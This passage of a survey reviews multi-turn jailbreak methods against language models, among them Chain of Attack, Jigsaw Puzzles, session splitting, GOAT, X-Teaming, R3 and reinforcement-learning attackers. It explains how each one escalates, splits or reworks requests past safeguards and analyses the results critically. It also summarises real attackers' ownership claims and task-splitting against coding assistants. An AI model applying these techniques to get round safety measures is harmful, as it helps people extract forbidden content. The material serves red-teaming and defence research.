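| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% |

For offensive content, the earlier messages sometimes lowered the attack's success rate, by 7.8 percentage points on GPT-4o and by 10.6 on GPT-5 mini. In preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that models refused more often when the messages mentioned the sensitive topic more often. The fixed version of escalation hardly works on some models.

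### Chain of Attack

In *Chain of Attack*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) judge an attack's progress by measuring how close the replies are in meaning to the forbidden request. They assume that in a successful attack the replies get steadily closer. For the measurement they use SimCSE, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings.

Before the conversation, an attacker model writes three possible chains of up to five messages, and the program chooses one to start from. It then sends each message to the target model twice, once within the conversation and once in an empty chat. In the notation of the first section, with x as the forbidden behaviour, the program calculates

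S_t = sim(x, M(q_t | H_{t-1}))

S′_t = sim(x, M(q_t))

The first value is the closeness of the reply with the history, and the second is its closeness without it. The program compares both with S_{t-1}, the closeness of the previous reply, and follows these rules:

- If S_t is higher than both S_{t-1} and S′_t, the reply has moved closer to the goal and the history has helped. The program keeps the turn and continues.
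- If S_t is lower than S_{t-1} but S′_t is higher than S_{t-1}, the message would have worked better without the history. The program deletes the last turn and goes back.
- In every other case, the attacker model rewrites the current message.

Suppose the chatbot's last answer about the sauce had a closeness of 0.5. The answer to the customer's next question has a closeness of 0.3 in the conversation but 0.6 in a new chat. Something earlier in the conversation has made the chatbot answer more cautiously, so the program backtracks.

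A reply such as "the sauce recipe is a secret" is very close in meaning to the request but doesn't reveal the recipe, so a separate judge, GPT-3.5, decides whether the attack has worked. The program stops when the attack succeeds or after 20 iterations.

On GPT-3.5, Chain of Attack's prepared chain alone succeeded on 28% of 50 behaviours taken from the PAIR study. Adding the feedback rules raised this to 68%, compared with 60% for PAIR, which never holds a conversation with the target model. The gap was wider on Llama 2, where Chain of Attack reached 28% and PAIR 10%, but PAIR was slightly ahead on Vicuna. Most successful attacks took about three turns, though Chain of Attack tended to use only a single message for the most aggressive requests. Adapting to the replies clearly helped, but these results from early models are weaker evidence that the conversation itself helped.

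### ActorAttack and ActorBreaker

A customer who wants the recipe could also approach it indirectly, by asking about the cook who invented the sauce, the farm that grows the peppers or the barrel in which the sauce ages. ActorAttack, later renamed ActorBreaker, looks for such routes automatically. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) presents the method, which is based on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people and objects alike as participants in a network. The "actors" are the people and things connected with the harmful goal, and questions about them can look innocent despite that connection.

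A language model generates the routes to each new goal and writes the questions in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, who rebuilt the attack from its components, the target model's replies matter mainly when it refuses, because the attacker then revises the question. A judge scores the replies on a five-point scale. The attack ends when it succeeds or the prepared routes run out.

Li and colleagues tested how much the variety of routes contributes to the attack's success, using DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. More routes led to more successes, but each additional route helped less. Removing the chain of reasoning that leads from each starting point to the goal reduced success much more than using fewer routes did. The attack seems to succeed mainly because it approaches the goal step by step, as Crescendo does, while the choice of actor seems mostly to give the attacker extra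 chances.

### Splitting a question within one conversation

Escalation makes a model more likely to accept a request by leading up to it gradually. An attacker can also try to hide the request from the safeguards. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) does this by splitting a question into fragments and sending them one at a time.

The attacker plans every message beforehand, regardless of how the target model replies, and never backtracks. GPT-4 picks out the words that make the question look harmful and cuts them into meaningless groups of letters. In the first message, the attacker tells the target model to expect fragments, put them together and answer the resulting question without writing it out. The attacker then sends one fragment per turn and asks for the answer in a final message. If the attempt fails, the attacker starts again, up to five times.

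The reported 93.76% success rate is an average over five models from 2024, with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, as the judge. A question counts as broken if any of five attempts succeeded. A single attempt succeeded about 77% of the time on average across these models. Asking the questions directly, also with five attempts, worked for 27% of them on Llama 3.1 70B and for about 5% or less on the other four models.

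The attack depends on the target model's ability to solve the puzzle. Cutting up individual words raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 80.6% to 89.4%, because fewer suspicious words remained for the safeguards to detect. On the weaker GPT-4o mini, the rate fell from 97.9% to 95.8%, because the model sometimes put the fragments together wrongly and answered a different question. The opening message also gives instructions about the form of the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

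The table lists results from the original experiments, which used different judges and allowed different numbers of attempts. For ActorAttack, it gives the results Weng and colleagues obtained when they used the attack as a baseline for their own method. All the target models date from before 2025.

| Attack | Target models | Judge | Attempts per behaviour | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
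| Crescendo | GPT-4, Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | 10 runs | 98%, 100% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Seven, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 3 runs | 94% and 91% on average (two test sets) |
| Chain of Attack | Five, including GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | Up to 20 iterations | 28–96%, depending on model and test set |
| ActorAttack | Seven, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Default settings | 59% and 55% on average (two test sets) |
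| Jigsaw Puzzles | Five, including GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | 5 runs | 94% on average |

The order of these figures is not a ranking of the attacks, because an attack with ten runs has more chances to succeed than one with three, and a lenient judge can raise any of the numbers. Later researchers therefore repeated the comparison under equal conditions.

### Splitting a goal across sessions

In Jigsaw Puzzles, the target model receives every fragment in the same conversation. The complete question never appears in a single message, but anyone who reads the whole history can reconstruct it. Session splitting removes this possibility. With the goal x divided into smaller goals x₁ to x_S, one per session, the final output is

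O = Ω(r⁽¹⁾, r⁽²⁾, …, r⁽ˢ⁾)

Here r⁽¹⁾ is the answer from the first session, and so on, and Ω is whatever the attacker does to combine the answers. Each session's history contains only one of the smaller goals, so no single conversation contains x.

The two methods also differ in who combines the parts. With Jigsaw Puzzles, the target model reassembles the question and answers it as a whole. In session splitting, the target model answers small, complete questions and the attacker combines the answers, so the attacker must know enough about the subject to divide the task sensibly and fit the answers together.

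An evaluation that scored each session separately would miss the success, because only the assembled recipe would score a 4. Some developers have started working on safeguards that link sessions.

Li and colleagues list three session-splitting methods. The first divides a program into functions, has the target model write each one separately and then assembles the code. The second has some models divide the task, others answer the parts and others combine the answers. The third uses AI agents that save intermediate results in files.

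It is debatable whether session splitting always involves a jailbreak. If the developer would accept each answer on its own, the model has followed its rules every time. The failure then lies in a system that can't detect the combined purpose. Training the model to refuse the parts would also affect people who ask about them for ordinary reasons.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 report by Cisco's threat research group Talos, analyses prompt logs that attackers left on computers running AI coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some attackers split risky tasks across several sessions and files and built the components slowly, so that they didn't trigger the models' safeguards.

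*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an attack toolkit that used more than a dozen AI agents with different roles. No agent had the complete objective, and no single task looked like a complete attack.

Many attackers used simpler methods than splitting a request. Talos lists claims of ownership among the most common. Attackers said the targeted equipment was theirs, and in many cases they did not have to prove it. Others described their work as part of a security competition or a bug bounty program. Some wrote a general permission into the files that an assistant reads at the start of every session. Talos found no sophisticated encoding. When a model refused, one attacker switched to a model without safeguards.

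In another case, an attacker with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to test their own defences against floods of internet traffic. The real purpose became clear only as the work progressed. The model then objected repeatedly, but its objections were of limited use because it had already delivered a basic tool that was valuable in itself.

These logs are better evidence of what attackers do than any laboratory test, but they come from people careless enough to leave them behind. Talos also describes the methods without measuring how often each one worked. Programmers normally divide a project into files and sessions, so a log of many small tasks doesn't prove that the attacker was splitting a request to deceive the model.

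### Why escalation works

The explanation with the most direct experimental support, mentioned in the first section, is that safety training based mostly on single messages carries over poorly to longer conversations.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 8B and the version of it protected by RR, one of the defences in Scale AI's study of human attackers. They trained small classifiers that used a model's internal activity to predict whether it was processing a harmful or a harmless reply. They trained the classifiers only on single exchanges, and the classifiers were more than 99% accurate on new examples of that kind.

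The researchers then took the final, harmful replies from five successful Crescendo conversations and varied only how many earlier turns came before each one. With more turns, the classifiers generally labelled less of the same reply as harmful. In four of the five conversations, adding just one earlier turn caused a sharp drop in the share labelled harmful.

The protected model's behaviour fits this result. RR's developers report that it reduced the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the unprotected model. *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* also supports this finding, since further training on conversations generated by ActorBreaker made models much more resistant to such attacks.

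The classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, so they may have reacted to some other difference between short and long conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their account a possible explanation. They also studied only one attack in depth, on one small model and its protected version.

Russinovich and colleagues suggest a second explanation, which is that language models tend to continue patterns and pay particular attention to recent text, especially text they have written themselves. They tested this on Llama 2 70B with a mild three-message example that ended with a request for a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated success from the probability that the reply would begin agreeably. This probability was 99.9% after both earlier messages. It fell to 17.3% without the first message, and to less than 1% when the last message named the word instead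 of referring back to it.

This shows that context can matter a great deal, but not that recent text matters most, because the drop came from removing the earliest turn. Weng and colleagues found better evidence for recency. Their attack still worked when they removed the early messages and kept the later ones, but it became much weaker when they jumped from the early messages straight to the last. The later messages were also more explicit, however, so their content may have mattered rather than their position. Neither team measured the model's attention directly.

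The third explanation, from psychology, is that people like to act consistently with what they have said and done, and language models may have learned this habit from human writing. *Foot In The Door* (2024), which predates the paper by Weng and colleagues and has nearly the same title, uses this idea, known as cognitive consistency, to explain several kinds of jailbreak. For language models it remains an analogy. Weng and colleagues describe their own analysis of the effect as preliminary. They report that the harmfulness of the replies rose from 2.32 to 4.23 on a five-point scale as the conversation went on, and they interpret this as a weakening of the model's safeguards. But the questions also became more harmful, so any model that kept answering would be expected to give more harmful replies.

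Two experiments count against the strongest version of this idea, in which a model complies because the earlier replies are its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the entire earlier conversation into a single user message, so that nothing marked the replies as the model's own. The classifiers' results were almost the same, and the attack generally still worked. Weng and colleagues recorded successful conversations with one model and replayed them to others. Conversations recorded with GPT-4o mini succeeded on 85% of behaviours when replayed to a model from Mistral, which had written none of the earlier replies.

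The content of the earlier replies can still matter. When Bullwinkel and colleagues hid these replies from the model, the classifiers labelled more of the final answer as harmful in some conversations. In others, little changed, probably because the attacker's messages provided most of the innocent context.

None of these explanations accounts for the differences Kumarappan and Mujoo observed between models. The same five messages worked on a third of the illegal scenarios with GPT-4o mini but almost never worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that Gemini's safeguards assess the last request independently of the earlier messages. This is a conjecture, since they tested the model only from the outside, and a separate filter could have produced the same result.

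## Attacker models that revise their plan during the conversation

Foot-in-the-Door and similar programs follow a plan made in advance and revise a message when the target model refuses it. Other attackers use a language model to read each reply, work out why an attempt failed and decide whether to try a different approach.

Such an attacker can revise either its next message or its whole plan. If the chatbot refuses to give a home cook the quantities, the customer can reword the question and ask for rough proportions, or change the plan and return as a caterer. In the notation of the first section, the first change affects only the message q_t, while the second changes the strategy σ_t and therefore every later message. Zhang and colleagues separate the two in their framework, where one module rewrites messages and another determines whether to continue, retry or start again with a new strategy.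 Rewording usually takes less effort, because a new plan can waste several turns of groundwork.

### GOAT: choosing among known techniques

In *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (2024), Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues at Meta gave an attacker model seven techniques and let it choose among them at every turn. They took the techniques from human testing and published jailbreaks. Some control how the target model's reply begins or which phrases it avoids, some hide the request among harmless ones, and others put the request in a fictional setting. The attacker model's system prompt defines each technique and gives examples, so a tester can add a new one by describing it in plain language.

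At each turn the attacker model writes an observation about the latest reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy and a message. Only the message goes to the target model. After the refusal in the restaurant example, the attacker might observe that the chatbot discusses flavours but not amounts, conclude that direct questions won't work, choose a fictional setting and ask for a story about a cook making the sauce. The attacker's input includes the whole conversation and its own earlier reasoning. GOAT uses a judge only at the end, so it needs only a third as many model calls per turn as Crescendo.

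GOAT had ten conversations of up to five turns each to elicit each of 100 behaviours. It succeeded at least once on 97% of the behaviours against Llama 3.1 8B and on 88% against GPT-4 Turbo. It beat Crescendo on every target model, but the five-query limit favoured GOAT because Crescendo escalates slowly by design. In successful conversations with Llama 3.1, the attacker overwhelmingly opened with a hypothetical scenario and used a wider mix of techniques by the last turn. GOAT starts every conversation with the same list of techniques and carries over nothing from earlier conversations.

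### GALA and AutoAdv: learning from earlier runs

*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GALA, short for Global and Local Learning Agent, which gives the attacker model a memory in the form of written notes. The notes start with six tactics from Scale AI's study of human attackers. After a successful run, the attacker model reviews the conversation, records any new tactic and updates its notes on which tactics suit which kinds of goal. It uses these notes for all later goals. After a failed run, it looks for the wording that caused the failure and writes advice for the next run at the same goal. This advice doesn't carry over to other goals, because lessons about wording may not generalise. The attacker model's weights stay the same throughout.

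During a run, GALA keeps a short "belief state" instead of the full transcript. It contains the stage of the conversation, a progress score from 0 to 1, the information obtained and still missing, the tactics tried and an analysis of the latest reply. In one example, the progress score rose to 0.7, but the target model refused because the messages had become too explicit. On the second run, the attacker used the same tactics with subtler wording and succeeded in two turns.

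GALA was tested on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with up to five turns per run and one retry. It succeeded on 87–92% of 100 behaviours, depending on the model. On the smaller Llama, Chen and colleagues also tested GALA without one or both of its kinds of learning. The success rate was 80% with neither, 83% with either one alone and 87% with both. GOAT, which they supplied with the same six tactics, also reached 80%. GALA's advantage over GOAT on this model therefore seems to come from learning, but it is seven behaviours out of 100, and chance could explain the smaller differences. Later comparisons may not settle this, because *ATTCK-R* (2026) rebuilt GALA without official code, and its version has no explicit belief state.

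*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) uses a simpler memory. Its attacker model, Grok 3 mini, starts with five or six successful examples written by people. It disguises a forbidden request, reads the reply and writes a follow-up if the judge doesn't score the attack as a success. In the pseudocode of a later version (2025), the program stores each successful message with its technique, score, target model and turn number, and uses this collection to give the attacker hints in future runs. It identifies techniques by keywords, so a message containing "imagine" might count as a hypothetical scenario. This method can show that a word appeared in a successful message, but not that the word caused the success.

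AutoAdv also adjusts the attacker model's temperature, a setting that makes its wording more varied when raised. One rule raises the temperature by 0.05 if the average score over recent attempts is 0.3 or less, and lowers it by 0.05 if the average is above 0.7. The first version succeeded on up to 86% of requests with Llama 3.1 8B, and a later version reached 95% within six turns.

### X-Teaming: dividing the work

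Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, divided the attacker's work among four roles. A planner writes 50 plans for each behaviour in sets of ten, reading earlier plans so that it doesn't repeat them. Each plan has a persona, a setting, an approach and a series of steps. The program picks ten plans at random and gives each up to seven turns, as follows:

1. The attacker writes a message for the current step, and the target model replies.
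2. The verifier, which is the judge, scores the reply from 1 to 5 and explains the score. A 5 ends the run.
3. If the score is at least as high as at the previous step, the program moves to the next step.
4. If the score has fallen, a prompt optimiser uses the verifier's explanation to rewrite the message, up to four times. Each rewrite uses one of the seven turns.
5. If the plan ends before the turns run out, the planner reads the conversation and adds further steps, keeping the persona and setting.

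The optimiser revises wording and the planner revises the plan. In the published pseudocode, only the best exchange from each step enters the conversation history.

X-Teaming succeeded on 94.3% of behaviours against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek-V3, using up to ten plans of seven turns each, or 70 queries per behaviour. It succeeded on 96.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but for that model the researchers used all 50 plans with ten turns each, which allows up to 500 queries per behaviour.

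They also varied the components one at a time, using a copy of Llama 3 8B with extra training against multi-turn attacks. Ten plans of seven turns without rewriting succeeded on 70.7% of behaviours. Allowing one rewrite raised this to 92.7%, and allowing two raised it to 97.6%. Using 40 plans instead of ten, without rewriting, also gave 97.6%. Adding an eighth turn, with ten plans and no rewriting, gave 92.7%. Either one more turn helped as much as a rewrite, or the results vary considerably between experiments. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 41 behaviours, in which case the rise from 70.7% to 92.7% would be nine behaviours.

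Li and colleagues used X-Teaming to compare three levels of planning, each with the same limits on turns and retries. The first follows a fixed strategy, the second revises its choices using feedback, and the third has an attacker model that reasons about its plan.

| Target model | Fixed strategy | Revision from feedback | Planning by an attacker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
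| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The success rate rose with each level on every target model. This is better evidence that revision helps than a comparison of separately built attacks would be. But each level changes several components at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better plans from the effect of better wording.

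### R3: deleting a failure but remembering its cause

A refusal left in the conversation is a problem for the attacker because the target model reads it before answering the next message. But if the program deletes the refusal for the attacker as well as the target, the attacker may make the same mistake again.

Novikova, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Remember, Retry*, tried to solve both problems by giving the two models different memories. Their method, R3, deletes failed turns from the history the target model sees, while the attacker keeps a short record of why they failed. The team, at the investment company Vanguard, published the work in October 2026. Each run proceeds in a loop:

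1. The attacker model reads the goal, the record and the turn number, but not the transcript, and writes a message.
2. The target model replies. The judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal, gives it a risk score from 0 to 100 for how much forbidden content it exposes, and explains the decision. Success ends the run.
3. If the risk score is no higher than the best score accepted so far, the program deletes the exchange from the target model's history. Otherwise it keeps the exchange, and the new score becomes the one to beat.
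4. Another model updates the attacker's record, whether or not the program has kept the exchange.

The program can delete up to ten exchanges in a run. After that it accepts every turn, even if the score falls. The record lists what the target model has disclosed, what it refused and why, what worked, and which directions remain open. In the restaurant example, the question about exact quantities would be gone from the chatbot's history, but the customer would have noted that the chatbot refused exact numbers and answered questions about taste.

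Parts of this design appeared in earlier work. GALA already used a compact record instead of a transcript, and X-Teaming's optimiser reads the verifier's explanation before rewriting a message. Novikova and colleagues say that Crescendo doesn't retain information about deleted attempts, but the original program kept refused messages in the attacker's notes. If their rebuilt version lacked those notes, it was a weaker baseline than the original. The study's attempt to measure deletion and memory separately is more novel.

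The experiments covered 90 HarmBench behaviours and the 15 tasks from the Crescendo paper. The researchers tested R3, Crescendo, GOAT and ActorAttack on six target models, using both a smaller and a larger Mistral model as the attacker. Each method had five runs per behaviour and at most 20 queries per run, including queries whose exchanges the program later deleted. One judge, CompassJudge-32B, scored every run.

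The table gives the HarmBench results for R3 with the larger attacker. The baseline column shows the best result from any of the three other methods with either attacker.

| Target model | Best baseline, five runs | R3, one run | R3, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6% | 24.4% | 42.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.3% | 24.4% | 41.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.3% | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.2% | 4.4% | 21.1% |
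| Llama 3 70B | 13.3% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.7% | 5.6% | 16.7% |

On three of the six models, one run of R3 (at most 20 queries) succeeded more often than five runs of any baseline (up to 100 queries). The paper's discussion gives the number of models as four, but its results don't support that. The abstract reports a lead of "up to 53%", but this is a difference in percentage points from the weakest baseline. The largest lead over a model's best baseline was about 33 points, or five of the 15 Crescendo tasks.

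On HarmBench, the smaller attacker with R3 also beat every baseline that used the larger attacker over five runs. On the Crescendo tasks, it did worse than GOAT with the larger attacker against both GPT-4o models. The low baseline figures, including 15.6% for GOAT against GPT-4o, are hard to compare with GOAT's original results because the judge, attacker model and behaviours all differ.

### Which part of R3 matters

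To find out where the improvement came from, Novikova and colleagues removed parts of R3 and repeated the attack on Llama 3 8B with the Crescendo tasks and on GPT-4o with HarmBench. These are average success rates over the two experiments, with five runs per behaviour:

| What the attacker reads | Program deletes failed turns | Attacker learns why they failed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
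| Short record (full R3) | Yes | Yes | 51.1% |
| Remaining conversation and the judge's explanations | Yes | Yes | 48.3% |
| Remaining conversation only | Yes | No | 36.1% |
| Short record | No | Yes | 35.6% |

The second and third rows provide the clearest evidence about memory. Both versions delete failed turns and show the attacker the remaining conversation, but only one also passes on the reasons for failure, and its success rate is 12.2 points higher. The form of the memory seems less important, because replacing the short record with the conversation and explanations lowers the success rate by only 2.8 points. The version with the short record does use less computing, averaging 6,092 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, against 7,570 for the version that omits the reasons for failure.

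The researchers attribute most of R3's improvement to memory, but the last row suggests that deletion matters about as much. An attacker with memory but no deletion does no better than one with deletion but no memory. No version in the experiment lacks both features, so the results can't show whether either helps on its own. The samples are also small. The average gives the 15 Crescendo tasks the same total weight as the 90 HarmBench behaviours, so one Crescendo task changes it by 3.3 points, more than the gap between the first two versions.

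### What a risk score can tell an attacker

R3's rule for keeping a turn assumes that a reply with a higher risk score is closer to success. Novikova and colleagues tested this assumption on their saved conversations. They grouped turns by score and calculated how often the run later succeeded, leaving out the successful turn itself.

On HarmBench, runs that scored above the lowest band, 0–20, were two to five times as likely to succeed later. Further increases added little, and in most combinations of test set and target model, runs in the highest band, 80–100, were less likely than average to succeed later. The researchers also measured how well the score ranked turns by their chance of later success, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and found 0.59–0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5 on the Crescendo tasks. An attacker can use the score to tell that the target model has started to engage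 with the request, but not how much further the attack has to go.

R3's rule explains part of this. Suppose the chatbot describes the sauce in detail but leaves out the quantities, and the judge gives the reply 90. The customer then asks how many bottles the kitchen makes in a day, which could help work out the quantities, but the answer scores only 30. R3 deletes that answer and any others that score 90 or less, until it has no deletions left. Runs that reached the top band without succeeding went on to succeed only 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for runs whose best score was between 40 and 60.

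The rule often caused this kind of stall. The program rejected about half of all turns, and only 15–21% of rejections came immediately before an accepted turn. Between 68% and 94% of multi-turn runs used up all ten deletions. The researchers conclude that R3 mostly works as limited trial and error with a memory, even though they designed it to raise the risk step by step.

Many other attacks make a similar assumption. Chain of Attack continues when replies move closer in meaning to the goal, X-Teaming rewrites a message when the score drops, and AutoAdv uses recent scores to set the temperature. Programs that search several conversations at once often use scores to decide which to drop. If the finding holds for these methods, small differences between scores are a poor reason to delete a turn or abandon a conversation. A useful preparatory question may score low because its answer contains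 nothing forbidden, and a shocking reply may score high even if it is useless. In one successful run, R3 achieved its goal with a reply that scored only 35.

However, the finding comes from one judge and one attack. The rule also determined which conversations the researchers could observe, and those that reached a high score without success may have had harder goals. X-Teaming may be less likely to stall because it accepts a score equal to the previous one and moves on after a limited number of rewrites. Novikova and colleagues suggest rejecting a turn only when its score returns to the lowest band, or resetting the score to beat once it reaches the highest band, but they haven't tested either change.

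### Dependence on the attacker model and an editable history

All these methods need an attacker model that will write the messages and can interpret the replies. Pavlova and colleagues used a model trained to be helpful regardless of safety. They found that attackers sometimes answered their own strategy instead of carrying it out. When Chen and colleagues replaced their main attacker with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, GALA's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 51%, and GOAT's from 80% to 34%. The weaker model rated its progress too low, misclassified partial compliance as refusal and wrote messages that were too direct.

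This qualifies Novikova and colleagues' conclusion that the information an attacker receives matters more than its capability. A good record can help a small model, but only if some model fills it in correctly. R3's records sometimes strayed from the goal. In one failed run against GPT-4o, the goal was a hateful political text, but the conversation drifted to the nyckelharpa, a Swedish folk instrument. The record had described each harmless change of subject as promising.

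R3 also needs to edit the conversation history. This is easy through a programming interface where the customer's software sends the whole history with each request and can leave out any part of it. Many chat products keep the history on the provider's computers and don't let users remove a refused exchange. Others let users edit an earlier message, which can have the same effect. R3 did much worse without deletion, so its success could depend considerably on which of these systems it attacks.

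Novikova and colleagues propose that providers keep their own record of refused exchanges and make it available to the model or a separate monitor. The attacker could then remove a refusal from the submitted history but not from the provider's record. They haven't tested this defence.

Most of the target models are old. R3 appeared in late 2026, but all six of its targets date from 2024, and the researchers say that testing the latest models would have cost too much. Its attacker models are equally old, so the results may overstate the vulnerability of current models or understate what a current attacker could do. The only 2026 target in these comparisons is Gemini 3.1 Flash, which Li and colleagues tested. It resisted the attack better than their three older targets, but the strongest version still succeeded on nearly half of the behaviours.

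## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

R3 and GALA store notes on what worked but never update their attacker models' weights. Other methods train the attacker on thousands of conversations, so it learns which messages tend to succeed.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward.

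Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, describe a multi-turn attack in these terms. Before turn t, the state is the forbidden behaviour x together with the history H_{t-1}. The action is the next message, q_t. The target model's reply extends the history and so produces the next state, and the judge's score s_t is the reward. The attacker learns to maximise the expected value of

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T

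where T is the last turn. Some other methods count only s_T.

A conversation history doesn't contain everything that affects the next reply, as the state in a true Markov process would. An attacker can read the chat but not the system prompt, and can't see whether a filter checks the replies or whether the service flagged the account yesterday. Two identical histories can therefore lead to different replies. This matters little in the laboratory, where researchers keep the target model fixed and often remove the randomness from its replies, but it can matter a great deal on a commercial service. The target model also has incomplete information. *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) includes the attacker's private reasoning in the state, but the target model sees neither that reasoning nor the attacker's goal. The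 history may also contain more than the attacker needs, if the effective horizon is shorter than the conversation.

Most of these methods use a training procedure called GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. The attacker holds several conversations about the same behaviour, and the program compares their rewards. For conversation i with reward R_i, it calculates

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

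A_i is called the advantage. If it is positive, training makes the attacker's messages in that conversation more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. The simplest version gives every message in a conversation the same advantage.

### Which message earned the reward

Suppose the customer gets nearly the whole sauce recipe in five turns. The judge scores each reply separately, and the score before the conversation is set to 1. All the numbers are invented.

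| Turn | What the customer does | Score | Equal credit | Change in score | Fall in final score without this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Introduces themselves as a home cook and praises the sauce | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | Asks about allergies | 2 | 0.6 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | Asks about opening hours | 1 | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | Asks for a shopping list for a similar sauce | 3 | 0.6 | +2 | 2 |
| 5 | Asks how much of each item to use | 4 | 0.6 | +1 | – |

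The score rose by 3, so equal credit gives each of the five messages 0.6, even the question about opening hours, which contributed nothing. If the customer had demanded the recipe at the fifth turn and been refused, equal credit would have penalized all five messages, including the ones that had worked.

Crediting each message with the change in score penalises the question about opening hours and gives no credit to the introduction that made the chatbot willing to help. It also gives the fourth message too much credit, because the previous question had lowered the score. A customer who learned from these numbers would skip the introduction and ask about ingredients immediately.

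The last column shows the effect of deleting one turn and resending the final message. This test correctly identifies the introduction as the most important turn. But if two messages had each established that the customer was a home cook, deleting either one alone might change nothing, and both would then score zero.

### Scoring the replies along the way

An attacker that learns only from the final reply gets little information about the earlier turns. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, add two rewards for every turn. The first is the harmfulness of the reply, or zero if the target model refuses. The second measures how close the reply is in meaning to the forbidden behaviour and gives more weight to later turns:

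h_t = (t / T) · sim(x, r_t)

Each message's advantage combines the final outcome with a weighted sum of these rewards from that turn on. The first reward is based on an experiment in which researchers inserted extra messages into existing conversations. Moderately harmful messages raised the average final score, but very harmful ones lowered it sharply.

Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, separately against four target models with seven to nine billion parameters. With three attempts per behaviour, the attacker succeeded on 86.2% of behaviours on average, compared with 81.4% when it learned from the final reply alone. Most of this difference comes from Google's Gemma 2 9B, on which the added rewards raised the success rate from 65.4% to 77.8%. On Qwen2.5 7B, they raised it by only 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers tested the rewards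 one at a time on Gemma, the first raised the success rate to 75.5% and the second to 70.4%, so learning to avoid refusals seems to have helped most.

MJ, published in July 2026, credits each message with the score of its own reply and the scores of all later ones:

R_t = s_t + s_{t+1} + … + s_T

It then compares R_t with the same sum at the same turn in the group's other conversations. In the sauce example, the introduction gets 11 and the question about opening hours gets 8. The 8 counts as low only if customers who asked something else at the third turn went on to get higher totals. A second version of MJ compares the immediate score and the later scores separately, then adds the results with a chosen weight.

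Park and colleagues prove that crediting every message with the conversation's total score also credits late messages for scores earned before them. For example, training may favour a fourth message that led to lower-scoring replies than another fourth message did, because its conversation had started better. This argument applies only when the total includes scores from several turns. If only the final reply counts, there are no earlier scores to misattribute, and MJ's formula gives every message the same credit.

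The ablation of MJ's credit rule fits this reading. The researchers trained Qwen3 4B against Llama 3.1 8B with the usual rules and with one that credited every message for the final reply alone. With three attempts per behaviour, the simpler rule changed the average success rate by about one percentage point. With one attempt, it reached 84%, compared with 87–89% for the two versions of MJ. In another comparison, crediting each message only for its immediate reply lowered success more, from 97.3% to 90.6% on Llama.

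Equal credit may work better than the sauce example suggests because useless messages also occur in failed conversations, so their credit and blame tend to cancel out over thousands of conversations. There are also few earlier messages to share the credit, since in successful conversations MJ first succeeded after an average of 1.67 turns.

MJ's main result is a success rate of 98.3% with three attempts, averaged over four target models. In the same comparison, SEMA, an earlier method that plans all its messages in advance, reached 86.6%, and TROJail reached 86.2%. But both used Qwen2.5 3B as the attacker, while MJ's main result used a newer model. With Qwen2.5 3B, MJ's two versions average 89.1% and 92.9%, so a large part of the lead comes from the newer attacker model.

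### Comparing conversations that differ in one turn

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, use the removal test during training. Their method, TRACE, takes a successful conversation, replaces one earlier turn with a note that a turn is missing, and sends the final message again. If r_T is the original final reply and r_T^(−t) is the reply without turn t, the credit for turn t is

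c_t = J(x, r_T) − J(x, r_T^(−t))

where J is the judge's score. In their sample of successful conversations, the attack failed without the missing turn in 47.1% of cases. The other 52.9% of turns were redundant. He and colleagues call the test an approximation, since turns interact and the note itself may affect the reply. Accordingly, TRACE gives these estimates only 40% of the weight when it divides credit among the earlier turns, and spreads the rest equally.

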